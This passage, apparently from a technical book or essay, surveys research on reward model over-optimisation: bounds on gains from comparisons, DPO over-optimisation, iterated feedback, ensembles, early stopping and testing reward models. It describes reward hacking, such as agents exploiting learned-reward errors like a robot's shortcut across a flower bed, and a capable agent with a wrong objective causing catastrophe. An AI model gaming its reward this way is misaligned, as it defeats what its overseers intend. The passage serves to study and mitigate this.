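Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the expected gain is no more than

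σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true utilities and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 4.9 with 10 million. A hundred times as much feedback raises the ceiling by about a quarter. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

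The ceiling applies to any use of the comparisons, including training a policy on them directly. But the proof assumes that the utilities of different answers are independent, so a judgement about one gives no information about another. Reward models are useful because the utilities of real answers are related.

The formula nevertheless fitted well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain when the labels had no errors. It explained about 95% when a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not include a trained policy.

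### Direct methods over-optimise too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that a policy trained by DPO can also have this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss. They varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model and had GPT-4 judge the results.

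With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. When the penalty was weak, policies did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

A direct learner trained on a fixed set of comparisons can raise the probability of answers that nobody has judged, as with the courier that drives into the drain. Rafailov and colleagues show that disagreement between users can also cause this. If one user prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two are equally likely, even if the policy always gives a third answer.

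Dropping the reward model removes the search for answers that it overrates, but the errors remain in the policy itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### Fresh feedback

The most direct remedy is to ask the user for feedback on the agent's current behaviour. In the flower-bed example, the next batch of behaviour to be rated would be full of the shortcut, and a utility function with an input for flowers could quickly learn to score it low. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) develops this idea into a method. Under certain conditions, training the policy to maximise reward also produces the examples on which the reward model is most wrong, and the method retrains the reward model on them.

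Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if the developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score would rise by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of the user. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each time was safest, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

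Developers can also update the reward model continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did so after every 64 comparisons, and chose questions about which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Updating the policy directly from new comparisons worked slightly better than training on the fixed dataset, but much worse than using a continuously updated reward model. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the user and judged the results.

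New feedback cannot correct a reward model that lacks an input it needs, and it may not correct causal confusion either. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the current policy's behaviour over 50 rounds, and the reward model still misidentified the reward despite a very low test error.

### Ensembles, penalties and early stopping

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. Suppose three of them score the flower-bed shortcut at −3, −40 and −50. Their average is −31, so the robot takes trip B. But if none of them has an input for flowers, all three score it at −3, and the ensemble is no better than one model.

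*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors in an ensemble of n reward models average out to zero, the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one that maximises the biased reward. Shared errors are likely because developers often build all the reward models from the same language model. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a policy under training also quickly finds answers that some models overrate and others don't. Using the lowest score instead of the average guards against this, but it also rejects good answers that a single model underrates.

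In experiments, penalties have helped only modestly. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a policy for diverging from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty scored equally well. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues subtracted an estimate of how far the robot had strayed from the training data, and performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit errors in the estimate too.

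Early stopping needs no extra model, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the learned score is no guide because it keeps rising after the true utility peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true utility. A developer can also reserve some of the users' time for judging the policy during training, and stop when they no longer judge it to be improving.

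The more capable an agent is, the stronger the case for restraining it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

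### Can people check a utility function before an agent acts on it?

If the utility function is separate, the designer can read it, test it and correct errors before any agent acts on it, whereas a policy mixes what the user wants with how to achieve it. This works well for the courier, because anyone reading the function can tell from the weight of +0.4 per step that the robot will dawdle, and from the two weights that the function ignores flowers.

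A reward model with billions of parameters may be as hard to interpret as a policy of the same size, but researchers can still extract some information from it. Tien and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each input rose slightly. The map for the reaching robot revealed a small reward for arm speed, which explained the spinning. But this reward model had only about a dozen named inputs, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. When a reward model scores text, its inputs are tokens, and no single token represents flattery or carelessness. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score may be easier to follow, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that more reasoning does not necessarily make it more robust to over-optimisation.

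A reward model can be tested without inspecting how it works, but the choice of test cases matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks contain answers from other models, while training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with the results of PPO training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy when the two had been built from different starting models.

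Tien and colleagues found the same weakness in EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences such as shaping. A feeding reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one learned from error-free preferences when EPIC was measured on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further away when it was measured on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced (0.164 against 0.130). Both comparisons require the true reward, which is not available outside an experiment.

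The more informative test is to let an agent optimise the function in a simulation and have people review the behaviour that scores highest. In the courier's case, a single simulated delivery would reveal the shortcut across the flower bed. This test doesn't require understanding the network, and it checks the behaviour that an agent would actually choose. A developer could also catch the shortcut by running a directly trained policy in simulation. With a separate utility function, however, the developer can use several agents to search for overrated behaviour, correct the function once, and retrain all of them on it. A more capable agent may still find an error later that the simulated ones missed.
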